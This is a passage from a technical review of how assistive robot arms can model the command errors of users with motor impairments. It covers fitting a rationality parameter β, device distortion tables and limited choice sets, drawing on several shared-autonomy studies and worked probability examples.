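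The device may affect a user's commands more than the diagnosis does. Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*, had eight people with spinal cord injuries and 12 without steer an arm through household tasks with a joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff device. The device strongly affected how often people gave commands, how smooth the commands were and how often people changed modes. On these measures, the two groups differed clearly only in how often they gave joystick commands.

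The results are a good reason to fit a separate β for each device. However, with so few participants, the study could easily have missed real differences between the groups, and the smoothness of the arm's path depended on injury as well as device. No β could capture the fact that one participant with a spinal cord injury could not use the joystick at all, and another, who wore a neck brace, could not use the head array.

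### Differences between people and over a day

Diagnosis is a poor guide to any of these numbers. The two people with spinal cord injuries who tested Nejati Javaremi and colleagues' sip-and-puff system had both been injured at the neck. Without assistance, one fetched the cup in two to three minutes with at most two collisions per attempt. The other took about eight minutes per attempt, hit something five or six times and succeeded in one of two attempts. The faster user had driven a powered wheelchair for 20 years, so experience may explain part of the gap.

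The people with multiple sclerosis varied just as much. Heenan and colleagues timed them putting nine pegs into holes and taking them out. The fastest took 19 seconds, the slowest to finish took 141 seconds, and one could not finish in the time allowed.

Such differences are a reason to fit β to each user, which would at least adjust for the size of their errors. It is less clear how long the fitted value would stay accurate. Nejati Javaremi and Argall note that how much help a person needs can vary through the day because of pain or fatigue, and over longer periods because of rehabilitation, illness or ageing. They compared people within a single session, so they did not measure this variation. If a user's errors were twice as large in the evening as in the morning, a β fitted in the morning would be four times too high by evening, and the robot would learn too much from each correction.

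### What a single number can still do

The case for a single β is strongest after the robot has filtered out the tremor and corrected any constant pull in one direction. The remaining error is often the sum of many small, unrelated errors, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian whatever their causes. The shape of the error distribution may still not match the task exactly, but β can then describe the size of the errors, as intended.

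Estimating a single β also takes little data. If H is known and the user makes 20 calibration pushes, each with three components, the standard error of β is about 18%. This is much smaller than the error from 20 choices between two corrections, because each push shows how far the user missed as well as whether they missed. A designer would need nine numbers to describe any average error and any pattern of scatter in three dimensions. A device with four commands would need 12 more, because each intended command could register as any of the other three.

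But some of these numbers need only a few trials to measure. For the weak user in the example, who always fell 0.4 N short with a scatter of 0.1 N, four pushes would give the average error to within about 0.05 N. A shortage of calibration data is therefore a poor reason to ignore weakness. It is a better reason to simplify the model of a device's rarer errors, which a short calibration can miss. If the device misreads 5% of commands, there is a 36% chance that 20 trials will contain no misreading.

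Clinicians already have software that could supply some of the missing numbers. *The Interface Usage Skills Test* (Nejati Javaremi, Sinaga and colleagues, 2022) describes how it shows arrows on a screen and records how soon the user gives the matching command, whether they get within 5 degrees of it and how long they take to hold it steady. A second task measures how smoothly they follow a path. The full test takes 30 to 60 minutes, which is long for someone who tires quickly, and the 2022 version covers only machines that move in two dimensions.

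Its accuracy scores also leave out the direction of each error. A user who always points 4 degrees to the left gets the same score as one who points 4 degrees to the left half the time and 4 degrees to the right the other half. β doesn't capture direction either, but the software stores the raw signals, so a designer could tell the two users apart without asking either to repeat the test.

| Cause | Prediction it breaks | Quantity that would describe it |
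|---|---|---|
| Regular tremor | Errors are independent (within one correction); their shape comes from the task | Frequency, amplitude and direction of the shake |
| Irregular involuntary movements | Errors are independent; their shape comes from the task | Size, frequency and duration of sudden departures from a steady movement |
| Slow response to what the user sees | Errors centre on the best correction | Response delay, combined with the arm's speed |
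| Weakness or low muscle tone | Errors centre on the best correction; every correction is possible | Average error with its direction; greatest force or reach in each direction |
| Noise that grows with force | Scatter depends only on the task and one β | Ratio of scatter to force |
| Fatigue | Errors are independent | Change in strength and scatter over a session |
| Misread sips, puffs or switch presses | Likelihood of an error depends on its cost | Probability of each registered command for each intended one |
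| Too few commands or directions | Every correction is possible | List of commands the user can produce with that device |
| Mode switching | Errors centre on the best correction | Time needed to reach the right mode from the current one |

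## Studies that fit β to each user, including people with motor impairments

A fitted β* combines everything that makes a person's commands unreliable, but it might still help a robot interpret them. The most direct evidence comes from people steering rather than correcting a robot arm. *Probabilistic Human Intent Recognition for Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2019) describes a robot that infers which object a person is steering its arm towards, so that it can help them reach it. Jain's dissertation from the same year reports the experiments at length. Jain fitted β* to each of 30 people, six of whom had motor impairments. The robot picked one goal from a short list and did not learn preferences such as how high to carry a cup.

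### From the angle of a command to a fitted value

Suppose a mug and a bowl are on a table. For each object, the robot works out which way it would move the arm if it were heading there itself. It then measures the angle between that direction and the user's command. A smaller angle makes the command more probable:

P(u | goal) ∝ exp(−β × angle)

An earlier version of the method, in Jain and Argall's *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, used a β of 0.045 for everyone. If the angles are in degrees, as the size of that number suggests, a command pointing 20° away from the route to the mug and 60° away from the route to the bowl favours the mug by e^(0.045 × 40), or about 6 to 1.

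The robot also treats nearby objects as more likely goals. At each reading, it adjusts its previous belief to allow a 10% chance that the user has changed goals, then multiplies the result by the evidence from the command and the distance. Once the most probable goal leads the next by more than 30 percentage points, the robot starts blending its own commands with the user's. If the lead exceeds 90 points, it supplies 70% of the combined command. β therefore affects how soon and how strongly the robot helps.

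Jain had each person steer the arm to known objects in a training task and chose the β* that gave the lowest log-loss. Log-loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the robot assigned to the true goal. A probability of 90% adds a loss of 0.11, 50% adds 0.69 and 1% adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the average most.

In a simplified example with two goals, a user's command points 40° closer to the right goal in eight readings out of ten and 40° closer to the wrong one in the other two. Log-loss is lowest when, after each reading, the robot is 80% confident in the goal closer to the command's direction, so the fitted value, β*, is log 4 / 40, or about 0.035. If the user gets only six out of ten right, β* falls to about 0.01.

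Because the goal is known and the scale of angles is fixed, the fit avoids the usual ambiguity between β and the strength of a person's preferences. But it finds the β that produces the best guesses about goals, which may not be the β that best describes the person's errors.

### Personal values against other people's

Jain recruited 24 people without motor impairments and six of the robot's intended users. Four of the six had spinal cord injuries, one had muscular dystrophy and one had cerebral palsy. Half of each group used a 3-axis joystick and the other half used sip-and-puff.

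After ten minutes of practice and the training task, participants did four more tasks. Three involved reaching for objects, and the fourth involved pouring into bowls and placing something in a dish rack. In one extra trial per task, they switched to a different goal partway through. They did everything first without help, then once with help from a robot that used distance alone and once with help from a robot that also used β*.

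The robot's predictions were significantly better with a person's own β* than with values fitted to other participants (p < 0.001). People therefore differed enough for the choice of β to matter, and a value fitted on one training task carried over to different tasks in the same experiment.

However, another person's β* is a fairly weak baseline. Suppose one user's commands favour the right goal 60% of the time and another's 90% of the time, with the same angles as before. The average log-loss is 0.50 if the robot uses each person's own β*, 0.77 if it swaps them, and 0.56 if it uses one compromise value for both. Most of the gain in this example comes from avoiding a badly matched value, which a sensible default would also do.

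Neither experiment shows whether a personal β* helps people finish tasks sooner than a shared one would. In the earlier experiment, 12 people without impairments finished faster when the robot used a shared β of 0.045 along with distance than when it used distance alone (p < 0.05). In the later one, people without impairments finished faster when it used a personal β* along with distance than when it used distance alone (p < 0.05).

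Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) still used a shared β in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, fitting a single value of 10 to 1,968 recorded cursor movements. They then tested their system with 12 people screened for neurological diseases that could affect movement. Their β is over 200 times Jain and Argall's 0.045, but most of the difference comes from the units. Farhadi and colleagues give angles a weight of 0.7 in their cost function, so their β amounts to 7 per radian, while Jain and Argall's 0.045 per degree is about 2.6 per radian.

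The rest of the cost in Farhadi and colleagues' model depends on how strong the command is. The ideal strength falls as the cursor approaches its goal, which could lead the system to infer the wrong goal for a user with weak muscles. Suppose the mug and the bowl lie in the same direction, and the ideal strength is 0.5 for the nearby mug and 1 for the distant bowl. A user who wants the bowl but can manage only 0.5 gives the ideal command for the mug. At a β of 10, each such command favours the mug over the bowl by about 4.5 to 1. Fitting a lower β to this user would weaken the false evidence, but the evidence would still favour the mug.

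### How much of β* belongs to the device

Joystick users had higher β* values than sip-and-puff users. Jain concludes that joystick users could give "more rational actions". Different people used each device, so the comparison cannot show how much one person's β* would change if they switched. It also does not show that sip-and-puff users made more mistakes, because a device with few commands can lower β* even if its user makes no mistakes.

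Suppose a sip-and-puff device is in its sideways mode, where the only commands are left and right. The route to the mug is 10° from straight right, and the route to the bowl is 80° from it. A user who wants the mug commands the arm to go right. If the robot considers only the angles, with a β of 0.045, this command is evidence of 23 to 1 for the mug. But a user who wanted the bowl would also be more likely to choose right than left, since left is 100° from the route to the bowl. If the robot accounts for left being the only other command, the evidence is just 1.4 to 1.

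A robot that ignores the limited choice set could reach the same 1.4 to 1 ratio by lowering β to about 0.005, roughly a ninth of its original value. Minimizing log-loss would move the fitted β toward this lower value, because the higher β makes the robot too confident.

The device's influence on β* could also have exaggerated the benefit of fitting β to each user. If the "other people" in Jain's comparison included users of the other device, some of the improvement came from matching β to the device. Using one β for all joystick users and another for all sip-and-puff users might provide much of that improvement without any personal calibration.

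### When β* did not help

For users with motor impairments, goals were often harder to infer from the joystick than from sip-and-puff, although Jain had expected the opposite because sip-and-puff sends so little information. For the three of them who used the joystick, adding their commands and β* to the distance did not improve log-loss in trials where they kept the same goal throughout. Compared with distance alone, the personal model also shortened their tasks less than it did for the three who used sip-and-puff. Jain suggests that limited finger and hand movement or tremor may have made their joystick signals noisy.

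At β = 0, the robot ignores the direction of commands and relies on distance alone. If the fitting procedure can choose a value close to 0, adding commands should never do noticeably worse than distance alone on the training task. Adding commands therefore likely failed to do better on the later tasks either because the commands added little to what the arm's position already showed, or because the β* from the training task did not suit the new ones. Three people are too few to tell which.

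The first explanation is plausible because the arm's position reflects the user's earlier commands. Random errors to the left and right partly cancel as the arm moves, so by the middle of a trial the position can be a better guide to the user's goal than the latest command. This advantage disappears when the user changes goals, because the arm is still near the old one. Consistent with this, the model with β* was generally the best at following changes of goal.

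Tremor may be a weaker explanation than limited movement, because Jain smoothed the data with a two-second moving average. If Jain averaged the commands themselves, at most 3% of the amplitude of a 5 Hz tremor is left, and β* describes only what remains, such as errors that occur because a user cannot push the joystick fully to the left.

If the average instead applies to the angles, tremor can still lower β*. Suppose a tremor swings a command smoothly by 30° to either side of the direction to the correct goal. The angle to that goal is never negative, so it averages 19° instead of 0°. The angle to a goal 60° away still averages 60°, so the correct goal's advantage shrinks from 60° to 41°. Jain describes the filter as acting on the "observations", which could mean either.

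Despite these problems, both versions of the assistance significantly shortened the intended users' tasks compared with steering alone, with either device (p < 0.001). The users rated the version with β* as slightly more useful than the one with distance alone. On a seven-point scale, the average ratings were 6.6 and 5.9 with sip-and-puff, and 6.9 and 6.7 with the joystick.

A robot learning from corrections would depend more on β*, because the arm's position would be less informative. While the robot carries a cup along its own path, the arm's position mostly reflects the robot's plan, so a brief correction may be the only evidence of what the user wants.

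Corrections also provide less data for calibration than steering does. A 30-second reach contains 15 two-second windows, each with some evidence of how reliably the person steers, whereas collecting 15 corrections would require the robot to make 15 mistakes and the user to respond to each one. The β* from a steering task may not suit corrections, because a person correcting an arm has to react to a motion they did not start.

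### Letting users set the amount of help

A good estimate of β is not enough to determine how much help a person wants. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people choose how much help they got, including four with spinal cord injuries high in the neck. All 17 used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards objects to grasp or bowls to scoop from, and they asked for changes to the assistance with phrases such as "more" or "a little less".

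An operator turned each request into changes in three settings: how confident the robot had to be before it helped, how confident it had to be to give its maximum help, and how large that maximum was. If a person asked for more help and then immediately for less, the operator made the next change half as big. The whole process took 10 minutes on average and never more than 15.

Each person did this for two tasks, so there were 34 rounds. In seven rounds, people chose settings that made them clearly slower than the highest level of assistance, which they had already tried. In 14, their choice required more mode switches. Gopinath and colleagues conclude that some people preferred to keep more control even when they performed worse.

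In the second round, people with spinal cord injuries asked for more help on average (p = 0.020), while people without injuries asked for less (p = 0.006). With the settings they chose, the groups' completion times no longer differed significantly (p = 0.096), but a study with only four injured people could easily miss a real difference.

A robot that calculated the amount of help from β alone would ignore these preferences. Two people with the same β* might want very different amounts of help, and someone who asks for less may just enjoy steering. Similarly, one user might want the robot to change its later behavior after a single push, while another might prefer it to wait for several. An interface could let users make this choice directly and use it to set the size of the update, without treating it as a measure of their reliability.

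Two more recent studies suggest that handing over control also has advantages, although neither included the people such robots are intended for. In Farhadi and colleagues' test, participants took 4.5 seconds per trial when they set the level of assistance themselves and 3.3 seconds when the system set it. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 healthy adults who controlled simulated kitchen robots with brain signals, eye movements and jaw clenches. They generally preferred full automation because it was less work. The system decoded some people's brain signals much more accurately than others', and a later analysis of the data suggested that customising the decoding for each person could help.

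### How long a fitted value lasts

Jain writes that the computationally slow fitting procedure is necessary "only once per subject", but the experiment did not test this by refitting anyone's β* later. Three years earlier, Gopinath and colleagues had warned that a good level of assistance might not stay good as a user's abilities changed.

*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how quickly a personal fit can become outdated. The team built sleeves that detect weak electrical signals in the muscles of paralyzed forearms. Software learns to recognise each person's attempted gestures and turns them into robot commands. It recognised gestures with up to 98% accuracy in two people with spinal cord injuries, one of whom used the system at home for 12 days.

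The researchers retrained the software whenever its performance got worse, a median of twice a day over more than four hours of use. The cause was usually a sleeve that had moved or a change in the contact between the electrodes and the skin, so the fit could fail even when the user's abilities had not changed. A β* for a joystick might last longer because a joystick has no electrodes to slip, but a shifted headrest or a straw at a different angle could have a similar effect.

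Yang and colleagues retrained the gesture recogniser but kept the confidence threshold at 0.75. The software treated any gesture below that level as rest, and at least six of 11 consecutive predictions had to agree before the robot moved. Unintended movements were rare and usually small. Retraining changes how the software interprets a person's signals, whereas lowering β gives the existing interpretation less weight.

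Fatigue can be difficult to track even when researchers cause it deliberately. In *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots*, nine healthy people moved a cup while wearing a robot on one arm, before and after a tiring weight-lifting exercise. The robot's estimate of the torque they could produce fell by 8 to 11 newton-metres, and its assistance rose by 0.25 to 0.3. Neither change was statistically significant, although the arm's tracking error increased significantly. The robot estimated strength, not β, but a β estimated from a few corrections could be just as slow to reveal fatigue.

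Practice should raise the fitted value of β. New users make some mistakes because they do not yet know how the arm will respond, and these become rarer with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the Boltzmann rule is not a model of learning. In one of its models, a person gets better at estimating the value of each action while β stays the same. If a designer fits β* after ten minutes of practice and attributes every error to the user's impairment, the robot will keep underestimating that person as they improve.

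When a user improves, it can also be hard to tell whether the cause is practice or a change in the robot. Between the two tasks in the 2016 study, people with spinal cord injuries became faster and switched modes less often with their chosen settings. They had also asked for more assistance, and Gopinath and colleagues attribute the improvement to that. If a robot refits β while also changing how much it helps, the effect of its help could be misread as an increase in the user's skill.

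One alternative to a fixed value is to keep updating the estimate, giving less weight to older observations. Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026) did this in simulation in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, but their robot estimates which of several models best fits the person's behaviour rather than estimating β. The models differ in how many steps ahead the person reasons about the robot. In the simplest model, the person ignores the robot, and in each later model, the person responds to a more sophisticated robot. The robot continually updates the probability of each model.

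During the task, the robot's estimates moved closer to the simulated person's true behaviour, and its accumulated cost was lower than with two simpler ways of choosing actions. But Ascencio Trejo and colleagues note that the robot cannot identify behaviour outside its set of models. A set that differed only in depth of reasoning would also suit motor impairments poorly, because reasoning more deeply does not strengthen a weak arm.

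A designer could apply the same kind of forgetting to β. If each new correction reduced the weight of earlier ones by 5%, a correction would lose half its influence after about 14 more. For someone who rarely corrects the arm, that might take a few days, which is too slow to track fatigue within an afternoon. The robot also doesn't know the user's goal during everyday corrections, so it could mistake a change in what the user wants for a change in reliability.

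The 2025 review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* describes a method that monitors a person's performance and expertise during a task to adjust how much the robot helps. This adjustment does not by itself show how the robot should interpret the person's next correction.

A short check with known goals would address that problem more directly. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for 20 calibration pushes, five pushes towards marked targets would give β with a standard error of about 37%. That is precise enough to detect that a user's errors have doubled, which cuts β to a quarter. The check would not reliably detect a 10% increase in errors, which lowers β by only 17%. But missing that change would make the robot's updates only slightly too large.

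## Models that separate what the user intended from what the device received

By refitting β, a robot can detect that a user's commands have become less reliable, but not what the user meant by any one of them. Suppose a sip-and-puff device changes the arm's mode when the user was trying to lower the cup. A robot with a low β gives that command less weight but still treats it as a request to change modes. Several research groups have built models that represent the cause of the error, though they tested these models mostly on steering or full demonstrations rather than corrections.

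### Working back to the intended command

*Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, by Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, breaks a command into three steps. The user decides what the robot should do, such as move down or change modes. They choose the breath they believe will do it, such as a soft sip. The device then registers a breath, which may not be the one they intended. The input distortion model covers only this last step.

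To compare intended and received inputs, the researchers show each user a prompt such as "Soft Puff", allow five seconds for a response, and record what the device registers. They also test whether the user remembers what each breath does, so that the robot can distinguish memory errors from poor breath control.

The percentages in this table are made up, for a user whose soft sips often come out too hard.

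| Intended breath | Registers as soft sip | Registers as hard sip | Registers as soft puff | Registers as hard puff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft sip | 70% | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| Hard sip | 3% | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| Soft puff | 1% | 1% | 88% | 10% |
| Hard puff | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |

Suppose a soft sip lowers the arm, a soft puff raises it, and a hard sip or hard puff changes the mode. The arm is in its vertical mode and the cup is clearly too high. Before any command arrives, the robot therefore gives an 85% chance to a soft sip and 5% to each of the other breaths. The device then registers a hard sip. The robot multiplies each of those chances by the matching entry in the hard-sip column:

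- soft sip: 0.85 × 0.28 = 0.238
- hard sip: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475
- soft puff: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005
- hard puff: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

Dividing by the total of 0.2865 gives an 83% chance that the user meant a soft sip and a 17% chance that they meant a hard one. The robot should probably lower the cup. If soft and hard sips had each had a prior probability of 45%, the same signal would give a 77% chance that the user meant a hard sip.

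Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall let the robot intervene only if the user's most likely intention differs from the registered command and the robot is fairly certain of that intention. Otherwise the command goes through unchanged. Without this safeguard, a user who really wanted to change modes could get stuck. The robot can also learn what the user intends from repeated commands. If the device's errors are independent, the chance that the user means a hard sip rises from 17% after the device registers one to 40% after two in a row and 70% after three.

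### Blocking a doubtful command or reinterpreting it

When the robot detects a likely mistake, it can block the command or replace it with the one the user probably intended. Ten people tested both methods by using a sip-and-puff device to move a point on a screen along set paths, controlling its two directions of movement and its rotation one at a time. The 360 trials, each limited to 50 seconds, were split equally between blocking, replacing and no help. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall do not report whether any participants had a motor impairment.

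When the robot replaced their mistakes, people were fastest, completed significantly more trials, and reported a lower workload. They were slowest when the robot blocked their mistakes, even slower than with no help.

The layout of the three modes helps to explain this. They formed a loop, so two switches in the wrong direction led to the same mode as one in the right direction. Without help, people could reach the right mode by repeating a mistake. When the robot blocked the mistake, repeating it had no effect, and the researchers suggest in their preprint that people had to stop and think about the correct command. Those who finished with either kind of help used the minimum of five mode switches, compared with up to three times as many without help. Although blocking reduced the number of switches without saving time, people rated it as easier than no help, and the researchers suggest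 using it for training.

This result is a reason for caution about robots that discard corrections they cannot explain. The robot in this experiment had access to the path that people were supposed to follow, so it had a good basis for identifying mistaken commands, but blocking them still slowed people down. A robot that is learning what the user wants from corrections lacks that information, so it would also discard some correct commands.

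The same missing knowledge also makes inputs harder to reinterpret. In the example, the robot's model predicted a soft sip because it included the fact that the cup was too high, but that fact is often what the user is trying to teach the robot. If the model instead puts the cup at the right height, it gives little reason to interpret a hard sip as a failed soft one.

One solution is to consider every possible intention under every possible preference:

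P(registered | θ) = Σ P(registered | intended) × P(intended | θ, β)

The sum runs over the breaths that the user might have intended. β now describes only how well the user chooses a command, and the table describes what the device receives. Suppose guess A is that the user wants the cup lower, and guess B is that they want it moved sideways, which requires a hard sip to change the mode. Under either guess, the user intends the appropriate sip 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. If the robot ignores the table, either sip favors the matching guess by 9 to 1. If it uses the table, a soft sip favors A by 6.5 to 1, but a hard sip favors B by only 2.5 to 1, because the hard sips received from this user are often failed attempts at soft ones. Lowering β instead would weaken the evidence from both sips by the same amount.

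The experiment did not test this kind of learning. In its simulations, replacing commands helped less when users often misremembered what each breath did, which suggests a limit on what the table can achieve.

Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, use the same principle for continuous commands. They assume that the interface adds Gaussian noise to the movement the user intended, and they combine the command with a prediction of where the user is heading:

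estimated intention = prediction + K × (command − prediction)

In one dimension, K is the prediction's variance divided by the sum of the prediction's variance and the interface's variance. If the interface's variance is three times the prediction's, K is 0.25. A user who commands a sideways speed of 1 when the robot predicted 0 would then get a speed of 0.25.

In a test by Song and colleagues, 26 people used a keyboard to steer a virtual robot around obstacles. They reached the target in 97.3% of trials with this help and 94.6% without it. The help also eliminated collisions. In the other 2.7% of assisted trials, they ran out of moves, sometimes because the robot kept overriding them. The researchers attribute these failures to training the predictions on paths from a planning program instead of each user's own movements. The danger is greater with corrections, because users make them when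 the robot's plan is wrong, and a model that bases its predictions on that plan would treat the corrections as noise.

### Working out what the user could have done

A distortion table helps when the device misreads the right command, but not when the user could not produce the motion they wanted and did the best they could. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, study the second case with a person who uses a joystick to show a robot how to carry coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but even their best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee.

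For example, suppose the possible motions spill 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the coffee, and the user can manage only the last two. The robot compares two guesses, that the user wants to keep the coffee in the cup and that they want to spill it. Under each guess, the best and worst motions differ in cost by 1. The user shows the robot the motion that spills 75%.

| β | Evidence if the robot counts all five motions | Evidence if it counts only the two the user can manage |
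|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 to 1 for spilling | 1.1 to 1 for keeping it upright |
| 4 | 7.4 to 1 for spilling | 2.7 to 1 for keeping it upright |
| 8 | 55 to 1 for spilling | 7.4 to 1 for keeping it upright |

The robot that counts all five motions assumes that anyone who disliked spills would have chosen a better motion. Lowering β does not fix this, just as it did not in the example of the nudge and the firm push.

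A robot will rarely know the user's exact choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey find that, if the user always makes the best available choice, it is safer for the robot to assume a set that is too small than one that is too large. A set that is too large may contain a motion that the user would have preferred but could not produce, in which case the robot rules out the user's real preference and can become certain of a wrong one. If the set is too small but includes what the user did, the user's choice is still the best one in it, so their real preference remains possible. At worst, the set contains only the motion the robot saw, and the robot learns nothing.

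If the robot learns nothing from a correction, a user who tires quickly has still wasted effort on it. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the robot will favour the right preference. A skilled user might pour out three-quarters of the coffee on purpose, and a robot that considered only worse spills as alternatives would mistake this for a failed attempt to keep the cup upright. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work by Freedman and colleagues in which some errors in the choice set made learning much worse and others made no difference.

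The robot cannot wait for users to reveal their limits, because people try to show it good motions. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a user can either tilt the cup or turn it over, and β is 5, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing the cup turned over in 50 demonstrations.

Their robot therefore generates alternatives that the user could probably have produced. Some are noisier versions of the demonstration, and others are similar motions that need fewer joystick inputs or fewer changes of input. The robot then looks for preferences that would make the actual demonstration better than these alternatives.

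The new method was tested in four simulations. In one, the simulated person could see only a short distance around the robot, and in another they could steer only one of three cars at a time. The other two limited how often the person could change their input, to imitate human reaction times. Robots whose models of people left out such limits became overconfident, while robots using the new method were more cautious and better at inferring what the person wanted.

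Ten students then used a two-axis joystick to demonstrate three tasks on a 7-joint arm. The researchers made each task impossible to demonstrate properly. In one, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle, but the joystick controlled only its position. In another, they added noise to the arm's movement while people tried to stack a marker. In the third, moving a cup across the table also tilted the cup. Using three to five demonstrations per task, the new method inferred people's preferences more accurately than a method that assumed they could demonstrate anything or one that considered only noisy alternatives. Participants also rated the new method significantly higher (p < 0.01).

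The imposed limits resemble those of an assistive device, and the added noise resembles an unsteady hand, but students provided the data by giving full demonstrations. A designer may also need to adjust some of the method's settings for each environment.

The same reasoning could apply to the weak user who can only nudge the arm. At β = 2, a robot that includes the firm push among the user's options treats the nudge as 7.4 to 1 evidence that the user cares only about speed. If the robot instead compares the nudge with not pushing, which would leave the height at 4 and the speed at 1, the nudge is 1.7 to 1 evidence that the user also cares about height, leaving effort aside.

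Designers sometimes deliberately limit the corrections a user can choose from. In *Q-OIL* (2026), people watched a simulated robot and took over with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller, when it needed help. The researchers let them move the gripper and open or close it, but not rotate it, so that they could intervene promptly and consistently. This should make corrections easier for many people. But a robot learning through such an interface should not assume that a user is happy with the angle of a cup just because they never correct it.

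### Smaller changes to the Boltzmann model

A designer could keep the Boltzmann rule and let β depend on where the arm is. A user might control the arm well near their body and poorly at the edge of its reach. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, gives each state s its own value, β(s), so that

P(motion) ∝ exp(−Σ β(s) × cost(s))

where the sum runs over the states along the motion.

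Letting β vary by state, as β(s), makes it even harder to separate reliability from preference. If a user's corrections to height are imprecise at the edge of the arm's reach, the user may find the arm hard to control there or may not care about height there. To separate the two, Lerner uses data from several people who share a goal but differ in skill. Users of assistive arms would share a goal during calibration, but not in everyday life. The method recovered the settings of simulated agents in a small grid world, but Lerner did not manage to run the planned experiments with human data. Like a single β, β(s) cannot represent an arm that always drifts to the right.

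The lapse model described earlier is another small change. It assumes that a fixed share of commands are random, which adds only one number but spreads the errors evenly across the wrong commands. The user in the sip-and-puff table makes errors on 13% of commands, averaged over the four breaths, so a lapse model with that rate gives each wrong command a probability of about 4%. When the device registers a hard sip, the robot then calculates a 51% chance that the user intended a hard sip and a 44% chance that they intended a soft one. It therefore changes the mode, whereas with the full table it would have lowered the cup.

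### Corrections that make sense only together

A user whose device controls one direction at a time may need several commands to make one correction. To lower a cup without tilting it, they might lower it in one mode, which tips it slightly, and level it in another. If the robot learns from the first command alone, it may infer that the user does not mind the tilt.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* tests a similar problem with two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries to the wrong side of a table. People could push only one arm at a time, so to redirect the bag they had to squeeze or stretch it briefly until they pushed the other arm. The robot scores the whole series of corrections under each guess about the person's preferences. The score is higher for better motions, with later ones counting for more, and lower for more total pushing effort. The robot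 compares this score with the best that any series of the same length could have achieved under that guess.

Nine people each corrected the arms in five episodes. The robot had to choose among three possible preferences, and it was right 82% of the time when it considered the corrections together, 53% when it looked only at the final motion, and 31% when it treated the corrections as independent, which is about the same as guessing. In an online test with 15 people and simulated robots, the final motion was about as informative as the whole series when there was one robot, but much less informative when there were two.

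These results are the most encouraging for people who have to correct an arm in stages, because they come from corrections to real arms and the robot needed no calibration data from each person. But the method treats people as able to push at any moment and in any direction, so it would need a more realistic choice set for a weak user. The robot could also misinterpret a user who is too tired to finish the series. If they lower the cup but stop before levelling it, the robot has only the misleading half of the correction.

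### Simulated people with separate impairments

Recruiting enough people with severe impairments to compare all these models would be difficult, so simulated users could be useful for early tests. Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019), in *Assistive Gym*, provide a simulator in which robots help people with tasks such as eating, drinking and dressing. It represents three limitations separately:

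| Limitation | How the simulator produces it |
|---|---|
| Tremor | Moves the target angle of each affected joint back and forth by a fixed amount of up to 20° |
| Weakness | Multiplies the greatest torque of each joint by a number between 0.25 and 1 |
| Limited range | Multiplies each joint's limits by a number between 0.5 and 1 |

Each simulated person gets one of these impairments at random. A designer could use this to find out which impairments a single β can handle, although simulating people with several impairments at once would require changing the simulator. The tremor would be too easy a test because it reverses direction at every step. At ten steps a second, that makes a perfectly regular 5 Hz shake, which disappears if the robot averages two successive readings.

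The simulated people also have nothing to correct. They receive care, either holding still or moving to help the robot. When they helped, the best robot's success rate rose by 30.4% on average. But the researchers trained each moving person and robot to maximise the same reward, so the two never disagreed about how to do the task. Studying corrections would require giving the person preferences that the robot does not know and a way to express them. No published study appears to have used these simulated impairments to test learning from corrections.

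Success in such a simulation would still be weak evidence about real users. In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) had eight people interact in virtual reality with robots trained on simulated humans, and found significant, unexpected shortcomings in the robots' behaviour.

### Judging a correction against the user's own baseline

A robot could combine a personal model of motor noise with a confidence estimate for each correction. During calibration, the robot would measure the user's average error and usual scatter in each direction. Later, it would work out what correction each possible set of weights predicts, add the user's average error, and compare the result with what the user did. In one direction, the comparison is

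surprise = (actual push − predicted push − average error) / usual scatter

If at least one set of weights gives a small surprise, the robot can explain the correction and learn from it. If every set gives a large surprise, the robot may be missing a feature.

When a robot models only height, the β̂ estimator gives the earlier push of 2 N down and 1 N sideways a value of 1.5, whoever made it. For someone with a steady hand, whose sideways scatter is 0.2 N, the sideways part is five times the usual scatter, so this person probably wanted to move the cup sideways. For someone whose tremor has a scatter of 0.7 N, the sideways part is only 1.4 times the usual scatter, so the robot can attribute it to the tremor and learn from the downward part.

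The same tolerance makes it harder to notice when the person with tremor does want the cup farther from their face, because one push is not enough to show it. If four separate pushes average 1 N sideways and their errors are independent, the scatter of the average is 0.35 N and the surprise is 2.9, so the robot would have good reason to ask about a missing feature.

For the weak user whose pushes always fall 0.4 N short, the baseline adds 0.4 N back, so it treats a push of 0.6 N as an attempt at 1 N. This correction fails at the limit of the user's strength. If 0.6 N is the most they can manage, they might have wanted 1 N or 3 N, so the robot should treat 0.6 N as the least they could have intended. The baseline also helps little when a user's device can push along only one line, because all their pushes look alike. The robot would then need other evidence, such as the user's answer to a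 question.

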